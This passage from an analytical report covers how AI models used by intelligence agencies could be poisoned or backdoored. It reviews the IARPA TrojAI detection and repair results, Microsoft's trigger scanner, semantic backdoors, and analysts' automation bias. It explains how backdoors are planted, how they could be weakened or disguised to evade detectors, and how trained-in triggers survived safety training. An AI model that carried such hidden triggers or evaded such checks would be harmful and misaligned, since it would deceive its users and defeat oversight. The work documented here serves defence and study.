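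Reese and colleagues also looked for attacks outside the laboratory by running their programme's detection methods on models from public repositories. They report finding no coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems. They write that most publicly known cases are academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts at poisoning. For example, researchers uploaded a tampered model under a name that resembled a genuine one, to show that people might download it by mistake. Spammers have tried to gradually change what Gmail's filter learns to treat as spam.

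The report warns that the absence of hidden triggers in the wild is not "a guarantee of safety", because attackers will have more reason to develop them as AI spreads. The search may also have missed existing triggers, since it could find only those that the programme's detectors could recognise. Reese and colleagues say that traditional methods are inadequate for today's large language models, so a clean result is stronger evidence of safety for a small image classifier than for the kind of model that drafts an analyst's summary. The search also looked in public repositories, whereas a hostile service targeting an intelligence agency would probably prefer to corrupt a contractor's private model, which no outside researcher could download.

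In the table, "attempted" means that someone appears to have tried the method on a system in actual use, whether or not it worked.

| Route | Demonstrated by researchers | Attempted outside research | Publicly confirmed against an intelligence user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Backdoors and false facts, in models much smaller than the leading commercial ones | Spammers against Gmail's filter; commercial poisoning, according to China's Ministry of State Security | None |
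| Retrieval | Yes | Probably the Pravda network; chatbots repeated some of its claims | None |
| Overhead images | Aircraft in simulation, cars outdoors | Possibly Russia's tyres | None |
| Prompt injection in evidence | Planted notes on invented disks | No case in a police investigation described in the sources above | None |
| Insider access | Yes | The ByteDance intern, without evidence of an aim to steer answers | None |

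The last column is the same for every route, but some routes are closer to producing a case than others. Anyone with a website can attempt retrieval poisoning, and chatbots have already repeated material from a network that may have been built for that purpose. An analyst who has asked a commercial chatbot about Ukraine may well have received an answer that drew on this material, and it might not have been recorded as an attack on an intelligence agency. A backdoor that quietly changes a language model's assessment of one country is much further from anything researchers have publicly shown, let alone found in use.

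### What the silence is worth

The failure to find an attack is strong evidence that none happened only if an attack would probably have been found. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an adversary has tampered with at least one of an agency's models. The agency then tests its models with a method that would catch tampering 30 per cent of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the observer's estimate should fall only to about 15 per cent.

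The public learns even less, because the agency might announce only one in ten of the attacks it discovers. An attack would then have a 3 per cent chance of becoming public, and hearing of none would lower the estimated probability that one has happened from 20 per cent to 19.5 per cent.

| Chance that the agency would detect tampering | Probability of tampering after the agency finds nothing | Probability after the public hears nothing |
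|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 19.5% |
| 90% | 2% | 18.5% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern depends little on them. With a better detector, the agency would learn a great deal, but the public would learn almost nothing as long as the agency kept most of its discoveries secret. The lack of public reports is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the danger. It is also a poor reason to suspect a cover-up, since an agency that had never been attacked would be just as quiet.

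An outside observer has to rely more on what attacks require and what else the attacker could do with the same resources. On that basis, planted web pages and crude physical disguises are the most likely forms of manipulation, because they are cheap, need no access and can fail without consequences. Corrupting a particular agency's model from the inside would risk losing valuable access, so it would make sense mainly for a state that expected a crisis and knew which question it wanted the agency to get wrong.

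The lack of public reports is better evidence that some attacks haven't happened than others. If someone had poisoned a popular public model to give false answers to millions of people, many users could have noticed, and none of them would have been bound by secrecy. If a backdoor affected one agency's detector on one aircraft, very few people could notice, and most of them would not be allowed to talk about it.

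## Whether a manipulated model can be detected and repaired

Analysts are unlikely to notice a well-hidden backdoor, so an agency has to look for one before it relies on a model. IARPA's TrojAI programme tested whether software could detect backdoors, and later whether it could also remove them.

### Why IARPA inspected finished models

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, began work in 2020 and added repair to the program's aims in 2022. IARPA (2024) lists four lead research teams, from ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International. NIST and three other laboratories tested the teams' work.

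Agencies often take a model from a contractor or a public repository, and they rarely see its training data. Reese and colleagues explain in the programme's final report that IARPA therefore concentrated on tools that examine a model after training. The inspector gets the weights, and sometimes a few sample inputs, and has to estimate the probability that the model contains a backdoor. Methods that search a dataset for poisoned items were mostly outside the programme, although an agency that trains its own models might find them more useful.

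### Blind tests on 19,264 models

The test teams trained 19,264 models during the programme and put backdoors in about half of them. For each round they published some labelled models, which the research teams used to build their detectors, and kept others secret. Each research team sent its detector to NIST as a self-contained program. NIST ran it on the secret models, on a machine with no network connection, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. The teams did not receive the secret models because researchers might have solved some cases by hand, and IARPA wanted automatic tools. Teams could resubmit about twice a day and adjust their detectors to the scores, so NIST kept a further set of models to check whether they had done so.

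The early rounds used image classifiers. The testers pasted a traffic sign onto a street scene and added a coloured polygon as the trigger. They later made some triggers work only in one position or one colour, or replaced the polygon with a colour filter over the whole picture. In the object-detection rounds, a patch on one zebra could make a model miss that zebra but find all the others. This is very close to what the airfield's owner wants. Other rounds covered question answering, malware detection and agents that move through simple game worlds.

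The testers added large language models late, after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers in 2023. These models are expensive to train, so the three rounds that used them together had only 194 models, about 1 per cent of the total. The first text triggers were too easy to find. A model that had learned the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only its first word. The testers then tried a subtler effect, still triggered by a fixed phrase, in which the model answered the question correctly but drifted into an advertisement for an invented product. The model also wrote new advertisements that were not in its training data.

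NIST first used a score that heavily penalised confident mistakes, and teams spent a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities to score better. It later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. ROC-AUC doesn't measure whether 80 per cent of the models given an 80 per cent probability of being backdoored actually are, so an analyst can't put a detector's output straight into a calculation like the one for the cargo tool.

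### Weight analysis

Training a backdoor into a model changes its weights, and weight analysis looks for statistical traces of this without running the model. ICSI's version starts with a collection of models already labelled clean or backdoored, and calculates the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer, the spread of the weights, and similar figures. An ordinary classifier learns which figures tend to go with a backdoor and can then rate an unknown model.

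Researchers at the University of California San Diego looked for signs of manipulation in the last layer of an image classifier, which has one row of weights for each label. If a trigger makes the model give every image the same label, that label's row has to respond to a much wider range of images than the other rows do. Its weights therefore tend to have an unusually large sum, which a standard outlier test can detect.

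The table gives ROC-AUC scores for ICSI's method and for a simpler one that separates clean from backdoored models with a linear rule. Each linear score is the best of seven versions in that round, so the scores slightly overstate how well the linear method works.

| Round | ICSI's weight statistics | Linear rule | Best other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | – | – |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | – | – |
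| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents I | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents II | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Language processing | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

In most of these rounds, ICSI's program checked every model in less than an hour. It took 34 hours on object detection, the task in the table most similar to counting bombers.

Weight analysis becomes less effective at detecting backdoors as models grow. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network doing a simple task has many weights it hardly needs, so a backdoor can spread across them in changes too small to stand out. The method also needs models of the same kind as the suspect, labelled as clean or backdoored. In one test on small image classifiers, 20 were enough for a score above 0.95, but few contractors would supply 20 extra aircraft detectors, including some with deliberate backdoors. Models are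 also harder to compare when they start from different random weights, because two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order. Sorting the weights first raised the score from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of models but lowered it from 1.0 to 0.80 on another.

Even a correct result gives the agency only a number. It doesn't reveal the trigger or what the backdoor does, so the agency has little to show a contractor who denies that anything is wrong.

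### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from the suspected behaviour to an input that causes it. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether anything can make the aircraft detector label bombers as transports:

1. She takes several clean photographs of bombers and adds the same faint patch to each.
2. A program uses the model's weights to calculate how a small change in each pixel of the patch would affect the probability of "transport".
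3. It changes the pixels in the direction that raises this probability, and repeats the calculation many times.
4. If it arrives at a small patch that turns nearly every bomber into a transport, including bombers in new photographs, the inspector has a candidate trigger.

She may have to repeat this for every pair of labels, and a detector with 20 labels has 380 such pairs, so the method is slow. Reese and colleagues nevertheless call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models got larger. It also produces something that other people can test.

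A well-chosen patch can also fool many clean models, as the experiments on evasion showed, so the search may find such a patch even when nobody has planted a trigger. SRI's TopoTrigger reduced this problem by favouring patches in a single piece and collecting several different candidates, which a classifier then judged by shape, colour and effect. But a method that searches for a compact patch is badly suited to finding a trigger that tints the whole image.

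Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images. A program can search an image by changing pixel colors slightly at each step, but it can't change a word slightly. It also can't try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² triggers of five tokens.

### Probes and weaker backdoors

The programme also tried linear probes on language models. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the numbers a model computes internally. Reese and colleagues report a mean best ROC-AUC of 0.935. The mean was 0.998 when the attacker's target text directly followed the trigger, and 0.865 when the target text was in a random position. A slanted sentence could appear anywhere in an intelligence summary, so the lower figure is more relevant. These figures are averages of best results, so an inspector who had to choose a probe in advance might do worse.

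All these scores depend on how reliably the backdoor works. Four detectors that were perfect on strong backdoors fell, at worst, to near guessing in a test of 12 language models with weaker backdoors, whose triggers produced the planted behaviour less often. In a question-answering round, however, the median fall was under 0.05. Twelve models is a very small test. If six were clean, each pair that a detector ranked in the wrong order would change its score by almost 0.03.

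An attacker could weaken a backdoor to escape detection, but it would then work less reliably. If a backdoor hides each bomber half the time, the analyst will see about six of the twelve, which is still more than the usual four.

### What the contest left out

NIST's testers knew that an inaccurate model could look like a backdoored one, so they tried to use only accurate models. An ordinary contractor's model may make more mistakes and set off more false alarms. The detectors were also trained on models built by the same people, using the same methods, as those in the secret test set. In later rounds the testers sometimes released only one clean and one backdoored example model, which was closer to real conditions. They never used a text trigger that changed the style of a whole passage, and their largest model had 9 billion parameters.

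The most misleading condition is that half the models in the contest had backdoors. Suppose an agency scans 10,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors, with a detector that catches 90 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. The detector will flag 9 of the 10 models with backdoors and about 500 clean ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its flags will be correct. If half the 10,000 models had backdoors, as in the contest, about 95 per cent of its flags would be correct.

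A second test would help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 33 models would fail both tests, and 8 of them would have backdoors. But both tests may well flag the same clean models because of the same unusual features. It would make sense to run quick weight analysis on all 10,000 models and slow trigger inversion on the 509 flagged, because trigger inversion can produce a trigger for someone to check.

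### Large language models and Microsoft's scanner

Reese and colleagues call large language models "a security crisis". They write that attackers can use abstract ideas or the context of a conversation as triggers, and that the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible.

Less than two weeks after the date on their report, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that challenges part of this judgement. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid searching every possible phrase by getting the model to reveal its own trigger. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced the poisoned examples more readily than the clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

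1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings.
2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in the results.
3. It puts each of these strings in front of some harmless questions and looks for three signs. The model processes the string almost separately from the question, its output becomes much more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
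4. It takes the ten most suspicious strings and tests whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had been poisoned to repeat one hateful sentence when they saw a trigger, and 5 of 6 that had been poisoned to write insecure code. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner didn't need to recover the exact trigger, because parts of it often activated the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. Two rival detectors did worse than their developers had claimed, but Microsoft ran the comparison itself, mostly on models it had poisoned.

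None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a scanner with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would pass all 13 about half the time. An agency scanning thousands of models would need a much larger test.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method requires no knowledge of what the backdoor does. This is true of the search for candidate strings, but the last step needs some measure of a suspicious change. To detect insecure code, they used software that finds security flaws. To catch a model that understates one country's military strength, somebody would need a measure of whether estimates had been lowered, and designing it would require guessing part of what the attacker wanted.

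The scanner also looks mainly for fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind its first step on a backdoor that responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. The experiment didn't run the whole scanner and was meant to support a competing method. But the result fits the limits that Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge, since they leave context-dependent triggers for later work. They add that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses, which would remove one of the scanner's advantages.

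Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, assuming the inspector already knows what the backdoor does. They succeeded with toy models but failed in more realistic settings. *BackFlush* (2026), which proposes another method, argues that existing detectors mostly assume explicit, narrow triggers and don't generalize to misinformation.

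The TrojAI judgement now seems too pessimistic about fixed trigger phrases in models of moderate size. It still holds for triggers based on a topic or situation. Those would suit a hostile intelligence service better, because an analyst will certainly ask her assistant about the airfield but will never type a random string by accident.

An agency can also screen the prompts people send to a model. *LoRAScan* (2026) does this for models with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers often add instead of retraining the whole model. In tests on almost 25,000 prompts, it rejected 98.5 per cent of those containing a trigger and let through 96.6 per cent of the clean ones. At that rate, an analyst who asked 100 ordinary questions a day would have three or four refused, and after a few weeks without a real attack she might want the screen switched off. The tests used attacks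 from a published collection, so the results for an unfamiliar trigger could be worse.

### Natural trojans

Reese and colleagues found that models often develop backdoor-like weaknesses without an attacker. Their example is a model that has seen cows mostly on grass and learns to associate the two. An aircraft detector could acquire such a weakness, called a natural trojan, in the same way. If nearly every training photograph of a bomber showed it on grey concrete, the detector might rely on the concrete and miss a bomber on red earth. An air force that discovered this could evade the detector by parking its bombers on red earth.

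A scan that found this weakness would be useful even though nobody had planted it, because the agency needs to know that its detector fails on red earth. But trigger inversion searches for an input that changes the model's answer, whether the weakness was planted or accidental, so the agency could infer very little from the result about whether it had been attacked. That matters a great deal if the next step is to accuse a contractor or a foreign government.

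A detector that ignores anyone wearing one particular military patch would be hard to explain as an accident. An attacker can avoid suspicion by choosing an ordinary trigger. Reese and colleagues describe "semantic" backdoors, in which the attacker leaves the images unaltered and changes only the labels of those that share a natural feature, such as a red car. Mislabelling every bomber on red earth would produce a backdoor that looked exactly like a gap in the training data.

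The training data would be better evidence than the model. If the agency can obtain it and finds 300 mislabelled bombers from one account, it can investigate that account. If Microsoft's scanner gets the model to reproduce poisoned examples, the output can partly substitute for the data by showing roughly what those examples contained. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a well-meaning developer may have included poisoned data without knowing it. The examples also wouldn't show who wrote them, and a third country could have chosen a trigger that pointed to somebody else.

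### Removing a backdoor

An agency could discard any model that failed a scan, but this is expensive if the model took months to train, and most of the flagged models in the example above were clean. IARPA therefore added repair rounds in 2024. NIST scored each repair by multiplying two fractions:

Fidelity = (share of the backdoor's success rate removed) × (share of the model's ordinary accuracy kept)

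If a repair cut a trigger's success rate from 90 per cent to 45 per cent and the model lost no accuracy, the score would be 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. A repair that removed the backdoor completely but halved the model's accuracy would also score 0.5.

The best result on large language models was 0.52. An entry under the name of NIST's sample program came third of seven, with 0.45. After two of the other repairs, the models scored about 25 and 23 per cent on a general-knowledge test with four choices per question, no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is an unsolved scientific problem. Repair can weaken a backdoor, but nobody can be sure that the model is clean afterwards, and repairing a model that was already clean probably makes it slightly worse with no benefit.

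More recent scores are higher, but they are calculated differently. The winner of the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a public contest in repairing backdoored language models, scored 91 out of 100 overall and 76 on its weakest task. The organisers used the geometric mean of usefulness and backdoor removal, which is the square root of their product. If both contests measured usefulness and backdoor removal in the same way, TrojAI's 0.52 would be about 72 on the newer scale, and the improvement would be real but smaller than the gap between the raw scores. A model could also score 76 while losing only 61 per cent of its backdoor, if it kept 95 per cent of its usefulness.

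Researchers are also learning why backdoors are hard to remove. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some patterns of internal activity showed almost perfectly whether the trigger was present but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other patterns stopped it. A repair that removed only the most obvious sign of the trigger might therefore leave the behaviour in place. The researchers knew in advance how their harmless backdoor worked, which an agency would not.

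It is also hard to verify that a repair has worked. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off a backdoor, and that their position in the prompt made little difference. The inspector must therefore test many variations of the trigger. A model can also contain several backdoors (the TrojAI testers put up to four in one image classifier), so removing one is little evidence that no others remain.

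Extra training can make a backdoor harder to find. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to behave badly only when the input contained a trigger, then tried to correct them with standard safety training. According to Reese and colleagues, this failed to remove the backdoors. Training the models on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes made them respond to their trigger more precisely, so they passed more tests while the backdoor remained.

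Retraining on checked data would usually be safer for a small model that detects aircraft, but few agencies could retrain a large language model. Most would have to replace a manipulated one with another supplier's model or stop using it for sensitive subjects.

### What an agency can learn about a model it buys

The TrojAI teams assumed they had access to a model's weights, as Reese told AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals. Agencies often use commercial language models as a service and never receive the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that its scanner doesn't work without them. The agency can send questions and read the answers, but it would find a rare trigger only by luck. For a scan, it would need the supplier to run one or let government inspectors do so on the supplier's machines. A supplier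 might agree to this for a large enough contract. The inspectors would also have to confirm that analysts were using the version they scanned, and repeat the scan after each update.

A small model from a contractor is easier for an agency to check. The agency can ask for the weights and, if the contractor adapted a published model, compare the two versions. Reese and colleagues found backdoors much easier to detect this way, because the inspector can look for odd changes instead of judging the whole model. The comparison won't help if the published model already had the backdoor. The agency could also pay the contractor to train a few clean models for comparison, which is affordable for an image classifier.

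If a scan produces a working trigger, the agency can confirm it within minutes and stop using the model for the affected task, whatever the cause. A clean result is harder to interpret. In the example of the 10,000 models, a clean result would lower the chance that a particular model has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500, assuming the backdoor is of a kind the scanner catches 90 per cent of the time. It would hardly change the chance of a backdoor that responds to a topic.

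A false belief that needs no trigger produces the same answer during an inspection as in normal use. If a language model has learned that an airfield used by bombers handles only cargo, an inspector can recognise the error only if she already knows about the bombers.

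## Whether analysts and their agencies would notice

When inspectors miss a manipulated model, the analyst who reads its false answers is usually the last person who can catch them. US policy relies on analysts to do so. ODNI's ICD 505 keeps staff responsible for the analysis and says they must be able to challenge and reject an AI system's findings. But analysts will reject a false answer only if something makes them suspect it.

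### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they overlook something because the machine didn't flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple version of an image analyst's job. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then saw an identification attributed to an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether that identification was right or wrong.

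People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those in the middle and 16 per cent among those with the most. Knowing a little about AI may therefore be riskier than knowing nothing. But some of these changes were corrections, so the figures don't measure how often the advice misled people.

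Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. The total includes rounds in which the AI was right, so these percentages understate how often each group followed wrong advice when given it. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

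The researchers suspect that military education and training in AI explain the gap, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though the two groups also took the test three years apart.

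Cadets in their early twenties are not yet trained analysts, and checking an AI-generated summary takes much longer than comparing a wing with a guide. The test also measured only errors of commission, so participants never had to notice an aircraft that the AI had failed to mention. Missing such an aircraft is the mistake the airfield's owner would want the analyst to make.

Studies of language models come closer to an analyst's daily work. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered a question, read a model's analysis and could then revise their answer. Average accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent. But with the worst model, participants abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 6.6 per cent of cases. If that is a share of all cases, they lost roughly one in seven of their initially correct answers. Some wrote that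 they had deferred to the AI as an expert. Because the analyses still helped more often than they hurt, a user would have good reason to keep following such a tool, which an attacker could exploit.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) gave some forecasters an assistant instructed to be biased while pretending to be objective. In at least one comparison, these forecasters were more accurate than the two other groups, mainly because they made fewer extreme forecasts. This result offers limited reassurance about a real attack, because the assistant was told to be a generally terrible forecaster, whereas an attacker would pick one question and prepare a convincing false answer to it.

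In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, one of whom works at the NSA, asked 32 US intelligence analysts to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones without AI advice. The analysts were right 72 per cent of the time, although they had unlimited time and knew that some of the pictures were fakes. Thirty minutes of training raised their accuracy by 9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Accuracy on real photographs rose by 14.2 points. Since about half the pictures were real, accuracy on fakes must have risen by only about 4 points.

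Analysts are hard to recruit for experiments. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) tested a language model with four image analysts from the Brazilian Air Force, because very few people have the necessary training. With four participants, one person's mistake changes the error rate by 25 percentage points. None of the experiments described here tested trained analysts with a language model that someone had deliberately made wrong about a chosen subject, so any estimate of how often an agency would catch such an attack involves a good deal of guesswork.

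### Why a planned falsehood is harder to catch

In the aircraft tests, a participant showed automation bias by giving up her own answer when the AI disagreed. An attacker can often avoid disagreement by reinforcing what the analyst already believes, which Heuer considered the easiest kind of deception. The experiments provide little evidence about false outputs that reinforce an analyst's beliefs.

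An analyst can also miss a planted source when using a check that would expose a hallucination. An analyst who looks for an article the model invented will soon find that it does not exist, but the planted page about the air show exists and supports the summary.

An attack that affects only one subject is also harder to notice because the model performs well on everything else. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation errors with a tool that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Users learn to check a chatbot that often makes obvious mistakes, but users of a backdoored model may get no such practice before its trigger appears. Better models could make this problem worse, because analysts would see fewer mistakes to remind them that the tool can be wrong.

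Good writing by the AI also makes manipulation harder to notice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that language models' advice seems more credible when they explain it fluently. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people who get fluent help with knowledge work feel that they understand a subject well but learn the least about it. An analyst who has learned less about the airfield is less likely to notice what the summary leaves out.

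The analyst may also influence the model without meaning to. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading language models on artificial data with known correct conclusions. The models that were most accurate when asked neutrally were often the most likely to change their conclusions when pushed towards a particular result. If an analyst asks a model to confirm that the aircraft are there for an air show, her wording may reinforce the planted page.

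### The case for relying on trained analysts

Analysts have protections that the participants in these experiments lacked. They know their subjects, their names are on the work, and colleagues review it before anyone acts on it. ICD 203 sets five analytic standards and nine tradecraft standards, and Harvard's Belfer Center (2024) writes that scholars and practitioners consider their adoption an important advance for the profession. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the strength of automation bias seems to depend partly on accountability, which somewhat supports the idea that professionals with a reputation to lose would be more careful.

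The cadets' results also support this view, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of the same age. Both groups seemed to reject correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This may reflect a healthy default of scepticism, but the researchers counted any failure to switch answers as rejection, and they acknowledge that some people may simply have been confident in their first answer. Scepticism can also be dangerous. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew disregarded it and shot the plane down.

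Teamwork should help a great deal if colleagues check independently. Suppose three people each accept a false output 8 per cent of the time, close to the cadets' rate. If they all examine the evidence separately, all three will accept the output only about once in 2,000 cases. If only the first person examines the evidence, and the other two read her report and each catch the error half the time, all three will accept it once in 50 cases. Agencies can't assume the lower rate just because three people have signed off.

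*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) first described the ship incident, in which review caught the false claim, but only at the last moment. Ynetnews reports that veteran officials told CNN that younger analysts may trust AI tools too readily. The cadet study compared young cadets with young civilians, not with older officers, so it doesn't contradict the officials' view.

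The evidence gives some reason to expect trained staff to question an output that contradicts what they can see for themselves, but much less reason to expect them to notice an aircraft missing from the output, or a false claim that fits their expectations and has a real source.

### What the rules ask of analysts

ICD 505, which ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed in April 2026, has several rules that would help an analyst who had doubts. Agencies must tell users how to report problems with an AI system's performance and have a process for responding. They must also keep data traceable from a system's inputs to its outputs as far as practical, test for unexpected changes in performance, and make sure their staff have basic skills in using AI.

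Most of the directive, however, doesn't apply to AI that is free to the public, unmodified, and used lawfully on the same terms everyone else gets. If an analyst asks a free chatbot a public question and adapts the answer for her report, the directive's rule on telling recipients about AI use apparently doesn't apply. This kind of tool is also the most exposed to planted web pages.

The separate standard on citing open-source material, which ODNI (2025) released to the public that March, may partly fill the gap. In GovCIO Media's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, an official says the standard allows analysts to cite an AI tool's inferences, judgements and scores, and to describe how the tool reached them. That helps a reviewer if the analyst cites the chatbot as a source. The guidance on AI data and supply chains described earlier, which allied governments co-signed,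 is mainly for people who secure computer systems. It would do little to help an analyst decide whether to believe a summary.

It is harder to find out whether analysts follow the rules. ICD 505 requires agencies to audit their AI periodically for performance and compliance, and to let their own staff review the results. A system could pass such an audit even if analysts using it never opened a source. To measure analysts' compliance, an agency would need to randomly sample AI-assisted reports and record how often the analyst read the original documents, declared the AI's role and kept the model's answer. It could publish the overall percentages without revealing what any report was about.

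Research on checking tools can also miss people who don't use them. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested how well 162 people judged AI-generated answers with different kinds of supporting information. The researchers excluded responses from people who seemed not to have used the information, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. This makes sense when comparing tools, but an agency would need to know about the people the researchers excluded.

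### Checks and what they would miss

Agencies could add several checks, all of which have a cost and fail against some attack.

| Check | Main cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each claim to its original source | Analysts' time | Omissions, and false originals |
| Ask a second model with different training data | Another system to buy and secure | Falsehoods that both models learned or retrieved |
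| Insert test cases with known answers | Experts to write and renew them | A backdoor on a subject with no test |
| Label AI-assisted text | Little money, but readers may stop noticing | False claims in text with a correct label |
| Red-team analysts as well as models | Staff time and some loss of trust | Attacks the organisers didn't think of |
| Set rules for working without a suspect tool | Spare staff and slower work | Attacks that nobody suspects |

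Tracing claims to their sources works best when it is easy. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, an AI system's explanations can make people rely on it too much, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than doing the whole task alone. Even at five minutes a claim, an analyst would need 100 minutes to check a report with 20 claims, so an agency should want its tools to link each sentence to the exact passage behind it.

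She needs to do more than look for other sources that agree with a claim. Kamali and colleagues cite research in which people who searched online to verify misinformation became more likely to believe it. Once she has traced a claim to its first publisher, she should ask whether that person could have known it was true. Tracing claims won't show her what was left out, so she also needs to review a random sample of rejected material, as suggested earlier for the police.

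The second model is useful only if it reaches its own conclusion, so it should get the original material and a neutral question, without the first model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* tests for a similar problem in models that look for security flaws in software, which may trust another program's assurances too much. One of its remedies is to make the model commit to a verdict before it sees the other program's results. Researchers have found that this kind of rule reduces over-reliance in people, so an analyst could also write down her own estimate before she reads the AI's.

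Even then, the two models may share poisoned training data, and the agency can't easily tell how independent they are if their developers keep that data secret. The agency could ask both models for sources and compare where those came from. A classified model trained mainly on the agency's own reports would be a better check against planted web pages, though it might repeat the agency's old mistakes.

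Test cases with known answers catch general unreliability well but, like random rechecks of reports, can easily miss a single planted fault. If a model covers 400 subjects and an agency tests 20 at random, it has only a 5 per cent chance of including the one subject that a backdoor affects, and the test must also include the trigger to expose the fault. The agency should therefore favour the subjects an adversary would most like to falsify, as with acceptance tests. It should also keep the test questions secret and change them often, because an adversary who learned them could leave those answers unaltered.

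A label can show readers that AI contributed to a report, but not which sentences to doubt, and most of the report may be accurate. Somebody also has to decide when AI's influence is substantial enough to need a label. Adding reassurance about the tool to the label could make things worse. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. A well-made backdoored model would also have passed its tests, so such reassurance might increase trust in a false answer.

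The agency can combine test cases with red-teaming by planting known false outputs in analysts' ordinary work. This would measure whether analysts catch errors when they aren't expecting any. Hershkovitz's wargames would test the same ability in a crisis. Organisers have to withdraw every planted falsehood before it reaches a real report. ICD 505 also allows staff to use malicious techniques against the agency's AI only with advance approval from its chief AI officer.

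The exercises should include plenty of correct outputs, and the scoring should penalise people who reject them. Otherwise analysts could get a perfect score by distrusting everything. Kamali and colleagues mention an earlier study in which training helped people to recognise fake faces but made them 5 percentage points worse at recognising real ones. Their own half-hour of training avoided that problem, so training can improve judgement without making people more suspicious.

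### Working without a suspect tool

An agency that finds one false answer may not know for weeks whether it came from an ordinary mistake or an attack. Hershkovitz says current research lacks ways to manage analysts' confidence in AI that has become unreliable. Under ICD 505, which provides part of an administrative response, an agency must tell the intelligence community's chief AI officer as soon as practicable about unexpected changes to its AI that could seriously harm another agency's work, and a central register records which models each agency has.

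Analysts also need practical rules that say who can suspend the tool and on what evidence, and that tell staff to save the suspect answer, the prompt and the retrieved documents before anyone changes the system. When staff redo earlier assessments of the same subject, they should start with any that a government is about to act on. The agency also has to keep people who can do the work without the tool, although working without it is feasible only for small tasks such as assessing one airfield, not for reading the 115 million EncroChat conversations.

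Suspending a tool too quickly would create another opportunity for an attacker. Someone who couldn't corrupt an agency's detector might plant clumsy signs of tampering just before a crisis, hoping the agency would switch the detector off. Where the evidence concerns only one subject, the agency could stop using the tool for that subject, have people check a sample of its other outputs, and keep it running for everything else. Keeping it running would be a mistake if an intruder controlled the whole server, so network staff should look for a break-in before analysts go back to the tool.
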